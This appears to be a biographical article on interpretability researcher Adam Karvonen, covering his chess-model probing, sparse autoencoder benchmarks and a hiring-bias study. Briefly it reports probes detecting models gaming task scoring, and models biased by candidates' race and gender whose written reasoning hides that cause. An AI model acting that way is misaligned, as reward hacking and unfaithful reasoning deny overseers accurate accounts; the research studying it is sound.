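# Adam Karvonen: from a self-directed chess model to interpretability research

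## From machine shops and software work to AI research

Adam Karvonen is a machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He worked in machining and then software engineering, and entered the field without a research degree by independently training and analysing a small language model that played chess. He has since co-led SAEBench, a benchmark for one family of interpretability methods, and was first author of the paper on Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers. CHIVE, a pipeline that he and three colleagues published in August 2026, finds unexpected model behaviour and tests its causes by editing the prompt.

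### What interpretability researchers look for

Training adjusts a language model's billions of numerical settings until it predicts text well, and the engineers who trained it can observe what it does without knowing why. The ambitious form of interpretability tries to explain the mechanism fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long pursued this goal by breaking networks into understandable components, but that over the past year it has moved toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe as a move from reverse-engineering to practical problems. Karvonen has worked in the field since early 2024, a period that spans this change.

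A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its activation. Activations contain rich information about the model's computation, but people can't interpret the raw numbers just by reading them, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a model's activations contain the information that a text is in French.

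One way to find out is a linear probe. The researcher collects activations from many French and English sentences and fits one weight to each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for French and low for English. If the sum also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain the information in a simple form. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a practical use of probes, detecting when a model games the scoring of its task. But a working probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

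Researchers can test that with steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. For instance, they can add the average difference between its activations on French and English text, then check whether the reply switches to French. Removing a vector tests the opposite effect.

For both methods the researcher has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

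a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here a is the activation, b a fixed offset, each d a dictionary entry (itself a list of numbers) and each f the strength of that entry. Almost all the strengths are zero for any given token. Ideally, the activation for a word in a French contract would be an entry for French plus an entry for legal language. But training rewards rewriting the activation accurately with few entries, which does not guarantee that an entry will match a concept a person would recognise.

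### Rocket parts, robots and formal verification

According to his October 2025 résumé, Karvonen founded a school robotics team as a freshman and led it for four years, also serving as its head programmer. In May 2019 he joined Thompson Precision in Kalispell, Montana, as a programmer of CNC machines, which are computer-controlled lathes and mills. He began as a trainee and within about a year and a half was making $20,000 rocket engine prototypes on five-axis machines. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025) recalls that his manufacturing work included prototype rocket engine parts for Blue Origin and Ursa Major. From September 2020 to September 2021 he programmed industrial robots and CNC machines at Rapid Design Solutions in Seattle.

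He was a research engineer at Galois, a company that specialises in making software provably correct, from June 2022 to February 2024. The only degree on his résumé is a bachelor's in computer science from Southern New Hampshire University, which he completed in March 2023 while working at Galois.

At Galois he led development of tools that used language models to safely restructure thousands of lines of code and to help with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. He wrote two posts about these tools for the company's website. The first, from August 2023, described applying GPT-4 to SAW, Galois's own verification software, and the second, from September, described using GPT-4 to help translate code from C into Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that C allows. He also built a language-model tool for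 constructing and querying knowledge graphs, which became part of software that Galois delivered to a client. His first listed publication, a conference paper on explainable AI written with seven co-authors, also dates from 2023.

The first post about his chess model appeared on 3 January 2024, while he was still at Galois, and the second on 20 March, a few weeks after he had left. The project that brought him into interpretability therefore began alongside a full-time engineering job, and he is the sole author of the resulting paper. Chess suited someone working alone because an ordinary program can compute the true position after any sequence of moves, so a researcher can easily check what a probe reads from the model.

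### MATS and the people he works with

Karvonen next joined MATS, a programme that connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. He says he started in April 2024. MATS's alumni page, *Adam Karvonen*, lists him in Neel Nanda's group in the summer 2024 cohort, which had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. MATS now runs each cohort for 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and offers selected participants an extension of 6 to 12 months. Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and says in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* that he has mentored 50 junior researchers in three years.

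Karvonen and Can Rager were both scholars in Nanda's group, where Karvonen worked on ways to evaluate SAEs. He continued this work during the extension, and it became SAEBench. He led the project's infrastructure and co-led its research, working with more than ten collaborators. Between September 2024 and January 2025 he also worked as an independent consultant, using SAE-based steering to stop a start-up's code-writing model from producing unwanted code. He then received a one-year grant for independent research from a funder not named on his résumé. By October 2025 he was back in the programme for MATS 8.0, working with Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI.

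Karvonen's most frequent co-author is Samuel Marks, now at Anthropic, who has worked on at least seven of his papers, from a 2024 study of SAEs on board-game models to CHIVE. The two also worked on a widely used code library for training SAEs, which Karvonen helped develop and maintain, and wrote a 2025 paper on bias in hiring decisions without other co-authors. Rager, another recurring co-author, worked on the board-game study, a workshop paper about removing chosen concepts from a model, and SAEBench.

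The connection with Nanda led to SAEBench, to a new type of SAE, and to a method for controlling what a model learns from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data). The work with Evans led to Activation Oracles, which Evans and Marks advised equally. Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong, who were at Anthropic, were also co-authors, and Kantamneni and Ong worked with Karvonen again on CHIVE.

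Outside interpretability, he has worked on verifying model inference, the running of a trained model, as a defence against the theft of model weights.

### His present position

Karvonen's affiliation changed at least twice in the nine months after December 2025. That month, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) listed his affiliations as MATS and Truthful AI. By June 2026, the title page of *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) listed him as "Independent". That paper grew out of a short MATS 10.0 project that he and Nanda mentored, two years after he entered the programme as a scholar.

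The latest dated evidence of Karvonen's affiliation is from August 2026. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) lists him under the Anthropic Fellows Program, through which Anthropic supports outside researchers working on AI safety. The accompanying blog post by Karvonen and colleagues, dated 21 August, describes the research as part of that programme. The paper lists his three co-authors, but not him, under Anthropic itself, so it is not evidence that he is an employee. The MATS alumni page and his October 2025 résumé are out of date on his affiliation. The alumni page still has him in the extension, with SAEBench yet to come, and the résumé stops at MATS 8.0.

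### A machinist's test for AI models

In April 2025 Karvonen drew on his first trade to explain why he expected AI to automate jobs unevenly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had worried that if AI automated only 30% of jobs, it would set the people whose jobs were automated against everyone else, but he had predicted that nearly all jobs would be automated at about the same time. Karvonen's evidence was a task he had been giving to leading models since the release of GPT-4.

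The task was to write a detailed plan for making a small brass part on a three-axis mill and a two-axis lathe. The part is 3/16 of an inch in diameter and more than ten times as long as it is wide. It has threads, two flats on opposite sides, and a hole drilled crosswise near one end. Most machinists in a prototype shop would consider the part routine.

Most of the models failed at describing the part, before they got to the machining. In two years of testing, no OpenAI or Anthropic model that Karvonen tried, including GPT-4.5, o1-pro and Claude 3.7, had described it reasonably. They missed the flats or described holes that did not exist. Several of the same models scored as well as some human experts on published tests of visual reasoning, and he took this as a warning about such tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, identifying most of the main features in about a quarter of its attempts.

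That made it possible to look at the physical reasoning separately, and Gemini's plans were full of mistakes. They usually didn't account for how a long, thin part bends under the pressure of the cutting tool or vibrates against it. When Karvonen raised the problem, Gemini suggested the textbook remedy of pressing a support against the free end, which can make soft brass of this thickness bow. A machinist might instead start with a bar four times as thick and cut to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the surrounding metal holds the part steady. This goes against the usual written guidance, and Karvonen describes it as something mentors teach.

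Another common plan was to grip one end of the part in a block, machine the features at the other end, and then turn the block 90 degrees to drill the crosswise hole. This was impossible because the hole belongs in the end inside the block. His overall impression was of "someone who can parrot textbook knowledge but doesn't know what they're talking about".

He blamed a lack of data. Programmers leave behind code and a history of every change to it, whereas most of what a machinist knows is never put into words. He also doubted that the training methods behind the progress in coding would carry over easily, because a defect may show up only years later and trial and error with heavy machinery is slow and dangerous. He says he caused thousands of dollars of damage in his own early years. He acknowledged that simulation could help, since it already handles most CNC operations accurately. He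 also thought AI systems might soon do AI research and find methods that need far less data.

He inferred from this that, for a period of unknown length, AI would automate much office work but few skilled physical jobs. He thought this could cause conflict between the two groups of workers, create popular opposition to further AI research, and give an advantage to countries with a strong industrial base, especially China.

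The test is narrow evidence. It used one part, and Karvonen alone judged the answers, although he published the models' plans next to his own so that other machinists could check his assessment. He extended the result from a brass part to the labour market mostly through an argument about data and feedback, which he called speculative. His conclusions are best read as a judgement made in spring 2025.

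He updated it within days, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. In replies on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that o3's vision was better than Gemini's and that both new models' vision was almost good enough for this part. Their plans were still physically impossible in places, and he said he now felt more confident in his argument. In the longer run, he expected current methods to bring very little progress in manufacturing unless automated AI research supplied new ones, but he called this "a low confidence take" and said a couple of simple tricks might prove him wrong.

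He thought AI research would be much easier to automate, at least in his own specialty. In another forum comment, he suggested improving SAEs as a good early target, because an AI agent could change the training objective, run the training and get a numerical score, often for about a dollar. Feedback in machining is slower and more expensive.

The models he tested are now several generations old. Later work by others bears on his argument, though none of it repeats his test. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team finds that newer models are improving at robotics, most consistently when they give high-level commands and much less so when they control movements directly. They still fail at tasks that need stable spatial memory or long plans without feedback. *FORGE*, which tested 18 models on three manufacturing tasks, including checking workpieces and assemblies, traces the main weakness to missing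 domain knowledge rather than vision. That agrees with what Karvonen concluded from o3. Fine-tuning on annotated manufacturing data significantly improved accuracy in the same study, so at least for inspection, models can learn some of the missing knowledge from data that people can collect. Planning how to hold and cut a part is a harder problem, and *FORGE* did not test it.

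## Experiments on chess and Othello models

Claims about what a language model represents are hard to check because nobody has a full list of the facts behind ordinary text. In a game, a program can supply the true position and determine whether the model's next move is legal. Researchers can therefore check a probe's output against the true position and measure how changing the model's activations affects its play.

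Two earlier results prompted Karvonen's project. One was that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text, played chess at about 1800 Elo. Elo is the standard chess rating scale, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini connected the model to a bot on the chess site Lichess and thought it played like a human. In one game it gave up a rook for an attack that looked threatening but did not work.

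The other was a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues of Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's. They trained a small model on 20 million random sequences of legal moves and recovered the board from its activations, but only with a non-linear probe, itself a small neural network. In a follow-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World*, Neel Nanda showed that a linear probe also works if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The colour that counts as "mine" changes every turn, and a linear probe can't undo that switch because it only computes weighted sums of the activations.

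Li's group had poor results with a model trained on about 133,000 games between humans. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen called this a major caveat, because most useful training data, such as working code, can't be produced by random sampling. He suspected that the human-game model had too little data. He could test this with chess, because billions of human games are available online.

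### Training Chess-GPT

Karvonen first considered fine-tuning open models with 3 or 7 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), but renting the graphics cards would have cost too much. He instead trained two much smaller models from scratch, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. Their main training data was 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in the dataset of human Othello games.

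Each game was a line of text in standard notation, starting with moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models processed it one character at a time, using a vocabulary of 32 characters. They were trained only to predict the next character and were not given the board or the rules.

The larger model reached about 1300 Elo within a day on four consumer graphics cards, and a model that Karvonen trained for a few more days reached about 1500. In the later paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), he tested the models against the lowest level of Stockfish, a leading chess program, set at roughly 1300 Elo. The larger model scored 64% and the smaller 46%, counting a draw as half a win. More than 99.5% of each model's moves were legal.

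He also corrected an early chart. His code had counted as a draw every game still in progress at about 180 moves, where the model runs out of input space. He had Stockfish evaluate those positions and found that Stockfish was winning 77% of them. He apologised for the mistake and said it did not change the Elo estimate.

To check for memorisation, he compared 100 randomly sampled games played by the model with the training data. By the tenth turn, none matched a training game. This rules out copying whole games, but the model could still have relied on familiar local patterns without keeping track of the board.

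### Reading the board and the players' skill

The board probes test that possibility. For each square and each layer, Karvonen trained a probe of the form

P = softmax(A · W)

where A is the activation, a list of 512 numbers, and W is a table of 512 × 13 weights. The product gives 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each kind of piece, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. As in Othello, the "mine" and "yours" categories worked best. A linear probe for white and black pieces reached only 86%.

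He trained the probes on 10,000 games that the model had not seen and tested them on another 10,000. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the larger model and 99.1% for the smaller. Probes on a control model with the same design but random weights got about 75%, so training explains the gap between 75% and 99%. The control probes could do fairly well without any real information about the position because many squares are empty and, early in a game, most pieces are still where they started.

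Karvonen used a second set of probes to test whether the model estimated the players' strength. The game text doesn't state this, but estimating it would help a model predict human moves. He first tried to predict White's exact rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the random-weight model, but he thought this comparison was uninformative because most of the players had similar ratings. He then used the probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model, compared with about 70% for the controls. He acknowledged that the probe might be detecting something that is only correlated with skill.

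The board probe was most accurate at layer 6 of the smaller model, while the 16-layer model did not reach comparable accuracy until layer 12. This surprised Karvonen, who had expected a model to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. The skill probe was most accurate at the final layer. He hypothesized that the model computes the board and some candidate moves in parallel with its estimate of skill, which then affects which move it chooses.

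### Accuracy per square and per board

One reader of the first post objected that accuracy per square can hide wrong boards. The post had given a figure of 99.2%, which came from a model trained on Stockfish's games (the comparable model trained on human games had 98.6%). A board has 64 squares, so 99.2% means about one wrong square for every two boards. If errors were independent, the share of boards with every square right would be

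0.992⁶⁴ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. For the paper's best figure of 99.6%, the same sum gives 77%.

Errors are probably not independent. A probe that puts a knight on the wrong square will often get two squares wrong at once, and this clustering leaves more boards completely correct. The share of fully correct boards is lowest when no board has more than one error. It would then be 49% at 99.2% accuracy and 74% at 99.6%. The reader's figure of 50% was therefore close to the lower limit for 99.2%.

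Karvonen answered other comments on the post, but his forum replies up to November 2025 include no answer to this one, and the paper gives no figure for whole boards. The objection doesn't undermine the finding that the model represents the board, since the controls were so much worse. But "99% accurate" doesn't imply that the probe usually recovers the whole position without a mistake.

### Deleting a piece and adding skill

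Karvonen acknowledged in the first post that interventions would give stronger evidence than probes alone, but he had done the project over a Christmas break and run out of time. He performed the interventions for his second post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, and for the paper.

In one experiment he removed a piece from the model's internal board. He took the move that the model rated most likely, for example a white pawn from c2 to c3, and subtracted the probe's vector for a pawn on c2:

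x′ = x − αp

Here x is the activation, p is the vector for the pawn, and α is the strength of the edit. The text of the game stayed the same, so the pawn was still on the board according to the model's input. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn.

Across 5,000 positions, 40.5% of the larger model's moves were legal on the changed board before the edit, and 92.0% were legal after it. The illegal moves before the edit were usually attempts to move the missing piece.

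Karvonen also checked the edited model's moves against the original board, where 85.4% were legal. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to the square where the pawn had stood. So the edit did more than discourage the model from moving that piece, which is good evidence that the rest of the model's computation uses the internal board.

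The method was still crude, because deleting the c2 pawn also made the probe's readout of the other pawns less clear. When he searched for the best strength in each position separately, about 98% of moves were legal, which he treated as an upper limit. More elaborate methods, including gradient descent on the activations, did no better than simple subtraction.

The other experiment changed how well the model played. Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players and from 2,000 between weak ones, and took the difference as a skill vector. He then added or subtracted it while the model played Stockfish's lowest level, with 5,000 games for each result. Half of the tests began from the normal starting position and half after 20 random moves. The win rates were:

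| Model and start | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The paper's headline claim of a win rate up to 2.6 times higher comes from the larger model, whose win rate after 20 random moves rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. In normal games, the same model's win rate rose by less than three percentage points.

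On his résumé, Karvonen describes the result as raising the model's skill level by 260%. But a win rate that becomes 2.6 times as high has risen by about 160%, and a win rate against one opponent doesn't measure general skill. By the standard Elo formula, the change corresponds to about 230 points in games that start with random moves and a little over 20 in normal games.

Karvonen attributes the large effect to the model imitating whoever seems to be playing. Twenty random moves look like the work of weak players, so a good predictor of text should continue with weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which fits this explanation, although he had trained the probe on ordinary games. Adding the vector recovered only about half of the lost performance. He could not tell whether a better edit would recover the rest or whether the model plays poorly in unfamiliar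 positions.

Another reader suggested that random moves might make any game more even. Karvonen tested this by playing two levels of Stockfish against each other. The stronger one won 81.2% of the time both with and without 20 random moves, so the sharp drop in Chess-GPT's results was not a general effect of random moves.

Later work suggests caution in interpreting such interventions. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper, studied how a different chess model represents pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more important one behind it. Editing the activations along a "pin" direction changed the model's evaluations, but two control tests, one of them with a placebo direction, made this result harder to interpret. Karvonen compared his edits with an unedited model and did not report a placebo. The missing placebo matters more for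 the skill vector than for the deleted piece, because the legality of each move is a much more specific test.

### How such models compute the board

None of this explains how a model works out the board position from a list of moves. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025), Mei proposed an algorithm for how a similar model trained on chess transcripts does this.

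*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report from Nanda's MATS group, found that an Othello model uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the model leans towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The researchers could not exclude the possibility that the model also uses a single compact algorithm, but they thought a collection of rules was more likely.

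Karvonen found this plausible and suggested that the model's design may force it. The obvious way to work out the state of an Othello board is to replay the game, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the model has only 8 layers. On this view, the model can represent the board quite accurately without following the rules as a program would.

### Using board games to grade sparse autoencoders

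The dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are harder to check than a probe, because ordinary language offers no known set of correct answers to compare them with. Researchers mostly read the text that activated an entry and judged whether it seemed to make sense. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used Chess-GPT and Li's Othello model to get a set of correct answers in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, presented at the NeurIPS conference. They trained more than 500 SAEs on each game.

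David Bau suggested this board-game study, which Karvonen co-authored with him, Marks, Rager and five others. Karvonen built the software for the game models and worked with others on the measures, while Benjamin Wright led the implementation of the new training method.

The answer key was a set of yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, it included 768 properties for piece positions, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and a list of strategic properties such as pins. The paper scores an SAE against them in two ways, both using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector has both good precision (it is usually right when active) and good recall (it catches most of the true cases).

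*Coverage* measures whether single entries match single properties. For each property, the researchers find the entry that detects it best, and then average those best scores:

coverage = average over properties g of [ highest F1 of any entry for g ]

An entry that is active only when a knight is on f3 and a bishop is on g4 gets a low score for the knight alone, because it is inactive on every board that has the knight but not the bishop.

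*Board reconstruction* measures how much of the position the whole dictionary captures. On 1,000 games, the researchers pick out entries whose activation correctly indicates a property at least 95% of the time. On another 1,000, they mark a property as present whenever one of its entries is active, and compare the resulting board with the true one. An entry can count here even if it represents a combination of pieces. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, his account of the work, Karvonen says this choice was partly inspired by studies showing that chess experts remember realistic arrangements of pieces well, but not random ones.

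His example is entry 172 of one SAE. Whenever it was active, there was a 98% chance of a white knight on f3. When it was above half its maximum strength, there was also a 98% chance of a black bishop on g4.

These are the best scores for pieces on squares:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
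| SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAEs on a random-weight model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The SAEs found real structure without training on labelled boards, but they scored 0.13 below the probes at reconstructing chess positions and 0.04 below in Othello, and their coverage was only about half as high. The low coverage is harder to interpret because, if the model itself stores common arrangements of pieces, a perfect SAE would not score 1, and Karvonen says nobody knows what the maximum should be. The reconstruction gap is more informative, since the probes show that the missing information is in the activations. But that gap also depends on the rule for turning entries into a board, and the probes were trained on the right answers.

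Results for strategic properties were uneven. The SAEs had an F1 score of 0.92 for recovering whether an en passant capture (a special pawn move) was available, but only 0.20 for whether a piece was pinned. It isn't clear that Chess-GPT itself represents every such concept.

The researchers used the same measures to test *p-annealing*, their new way of training SAEs. Ideally, training would penalise the number of active entries, but a simple count gives the training process no slope to follow. The usual substitute penalises the sum of their strengths, which has the side effect of making every strength too small. P-annealing uses the penalty

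λ · Σ fᵢᵖ

where f is the strength of an entry and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At p = 1 this is the usual sum, and an entry with strength 4 costs four times as much as one with strength 1. At p = 0.2 it costs only about 1.3 times as much, so the penalty comes close to counting entries. Starting with a low p tends to trap training in a poor solution. The method therefore begins at 1 and gradually lowers p to 0.2, adjusting λ so that the overall penalty doesn't jump.

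SAEs trained this way beat standard ones and had coverage comparable to gated SAEs, a Google DeepMind design that needs 50% more computation each time it runs. Gated SAEs did better on one older measure, how well the game model still predicts moves when the SAE's output replaces its real activations. The new measures also showed differences between SAEs that the older ones did not. Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 entries improved both coverage and reconstruction but made no visible difference on the older measures.

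Other researchers still use games this way. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 thesis from UCLA, scores dictionary entries against hand-written features of a six-by-six Othello board, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses Li's Othello model to study the detection of rule violations. But Karvonen and colleagues pointed out that their own measures apply only to chess and Othello, and that researchers themselves had chosen the properties. Results from the games could not show whether an SAE method that does well on a chess board also does well on ordinary language.

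## Benchmarks and interventions on language models

Ordinary text has no true board position to check against, so researchers judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models mainly by two numbers that need no answer key. The first is sparsity, usually written L0, which is the average number of dictionary entries active on each token. A lower L0 should make an activation easier to read. The second is fidelity, or how well the SAE's output can stand in for the real activation. One way to measure it is to put that output back into the language model and see how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token:

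loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H_original)

H is the model's prediction error. H_original is the error with the model's real activations, H_SAE is the error with the SAE's reconstruction of them, and H₀ is the error with zeros in their place. If H_original is 2, H₀ is 10 and H_SAE is 2.4, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss.

Neither L0 nor fidelity depends on whether the dictionary entries mean anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an SAE with an unlimited dictionary, which could keep a separate entry for every possible activation. It would have an L0 of 1 and perfect fidelity, but nobody would learn anything from it.

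A more realistic problem is feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but training favours fewer active entries, so it can fold "starts with S" into the snake entry and leave the general entry off. The general entry may then be active on 95% of words starting with S and miss the rest for no obvious reason. Larger dictionaries have more specific entries that can cause such gaps, so an SAE can score better on the standard measures while its general entries become less reliable.

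### Removing one concept and leaving the others

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager, Marks and Nanda (2024) proposed judging an SAE by how well it performs a task. They took the task from SHIFT, an earlier method by Marks and others in which a person looks through the SAE features that influence a classifier and deletes those that shouldn't matter.

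One version uses short professional biographies. The researchers train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier therefore learns gender along with profession. The researchers then set the SAE entries that carry the gender signal to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

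score = (A_after − A_before) / (A_clean − A_before)

A is accuracy, and A_clean is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 81% and the clean classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.7. A high score is possible only if the SAE represents gender in a few entries that represent little else.

The researchers automated the human step by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the entries. It agreed moderately with their own labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so one can skip the filter and get a result in seconds.

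Few datasets have such a pair of labels, but the researchers' other test, targeted probe perturbation, works with any set of text categories. They train a probe for each category, delete the entries most relevant to one category, and check whether only that category's probe gets worse.

Both tests distinguished newer SAE designs from the standard one, and scores generally rose during training. The researchers chose the number of entries to delete somewhat arbitrarily, increasing it until the differences between SAEs were statistically significant, so the tests are better for ranking SAEs than for measuring how good each one is. The gender task was also easier than it looked. Marks later acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text works well too, which made him less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder cases.

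### SAEBench

SAEBench combined these two tests with six others:

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe an entry and use the description to predict where it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single entry, or a few, can detect a known concept such as sentiment |
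| Feature absorption | How often the main entries for a first letter miss words that start with it |
| RAVEL | Whether editing entries can change one fact and leave related facts alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its language stays French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing entries removes hazardous biology knowledge but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting entries removes an unwanted signal, as in the professor and nurse test |
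| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one category's entries affects only that category |

The researchers trained more than 200 SAEs on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 entries, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The SAEs came in seven designs, which differ largely in how they limit the number of active entries. The original ReLU design penalises the entries' total strength. TopK keeps the K strongest entries on each token, and BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more entries than others. The seven also included P-annealing, from the board-game study.

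Better fidelity did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. When L0 was below 100, BatchTopK had the best fidelity and the Matryoshka design ranked fifth, but Matryoshka did best on five of the eight evaluations in the usual L0 range. P-annealing ranked sixth on fidelity but consistently showed less absorption than gated SAEs, which ranked fourth on fidelity.

Larger dictionaries generally improved fidelity and automated interpretability, but most designs scored worse on absorption and on removing spurious correlations. This pattern remained when the researchers varied the number of deleted entries to check whether it arose because deleting 20 entries removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

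Consistent with this finding, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) showed that training an SAE partly on the language model's predictions during only the last 25 million tokens of training cut the increase in prediction error by 20–50% but had mixed effects on SAEBench scores.

Some of the eight evaluations provide stronger evidence than others. Sparse probing scores fell in a narrow range and barely separated the designs. Only one of the unlearning test sets was usable, because Gemma-2-2B lacked the knowledge needed for the others. Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because the small model represents concepts such as professions less well. Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the evaluations into a single score, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

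A more basic limit is that SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. Baselines outperform SAEs on several of the tasks, according to the paper. The benchmark can therefore help a researcher choose among SAEs, but a high score is not evidence that an SAE is the right method for a task.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Karvonen co-designed the suite and worked on the code for every evaluation except absorption. He and Rager trained the SAEs and wrote most of the first draft.

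### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

Karvonen was also a co-author of the design that did best. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named it after Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment, the smallest dictionary is the first 2,048 entries. The next consists of the first 6,144, including those 2,048, and the largest has all 65,536. Training adds up the errors from five separate attempts to rewrite the same activation, one with each dictionary:

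error = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x is the real activation and x̂ₘ is the version built from only the first m entries.

This removes most of the incentive for absorption. The smallest dictionary is too small to have an entry for every word, so it has to describe "snake" with general entries such as "starts with S". If a snake entry later in the list took over that information and the general entry became inactive, the smallest dictionary's error would rise.

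At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. They needed one entry per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less of the variation in the activations, 70% instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

The absorption result is strong, but it comes from first-letter tasks that test for the failure the design was meant to prevent. The better scores at isolating professions and other concepts are more informative, although Karvonen had helped develop those tests as well. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs will find the same useful entries.

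### Bias in hiring decisions

Earlier studies had found that language models screened job candidates without much racial or gender bias if the prompt told them not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this held for prompts more like those an employer would use.

They gave the models real résumés from information technology and changed the candidate's name to signal race and gender. In each prompt, they told the model to act as a screening agent and included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. The model answered yes or no, and in some tests it wrote out its reasoning first. The realistic prompts added company details (its name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page), an instruction to accept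 only the top 10% of candidates, or both.

With the simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Adding details about Meta raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, from 2 to 11 percentage points. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points. These figures are averages over the four anti-bias instructions. For some combinations of model, context and instruction, the gap reached 15 points. The gaps that appeared always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

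The cause was hard to identify. When Karvonen and Marks removed all phrases about diversity from Meta's description, the gaps stayed about the same. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing made the racial gap disappear, but it returned when they were also told to select only the top 10%.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained to reason, changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but that signal never appeared in its reasoning.

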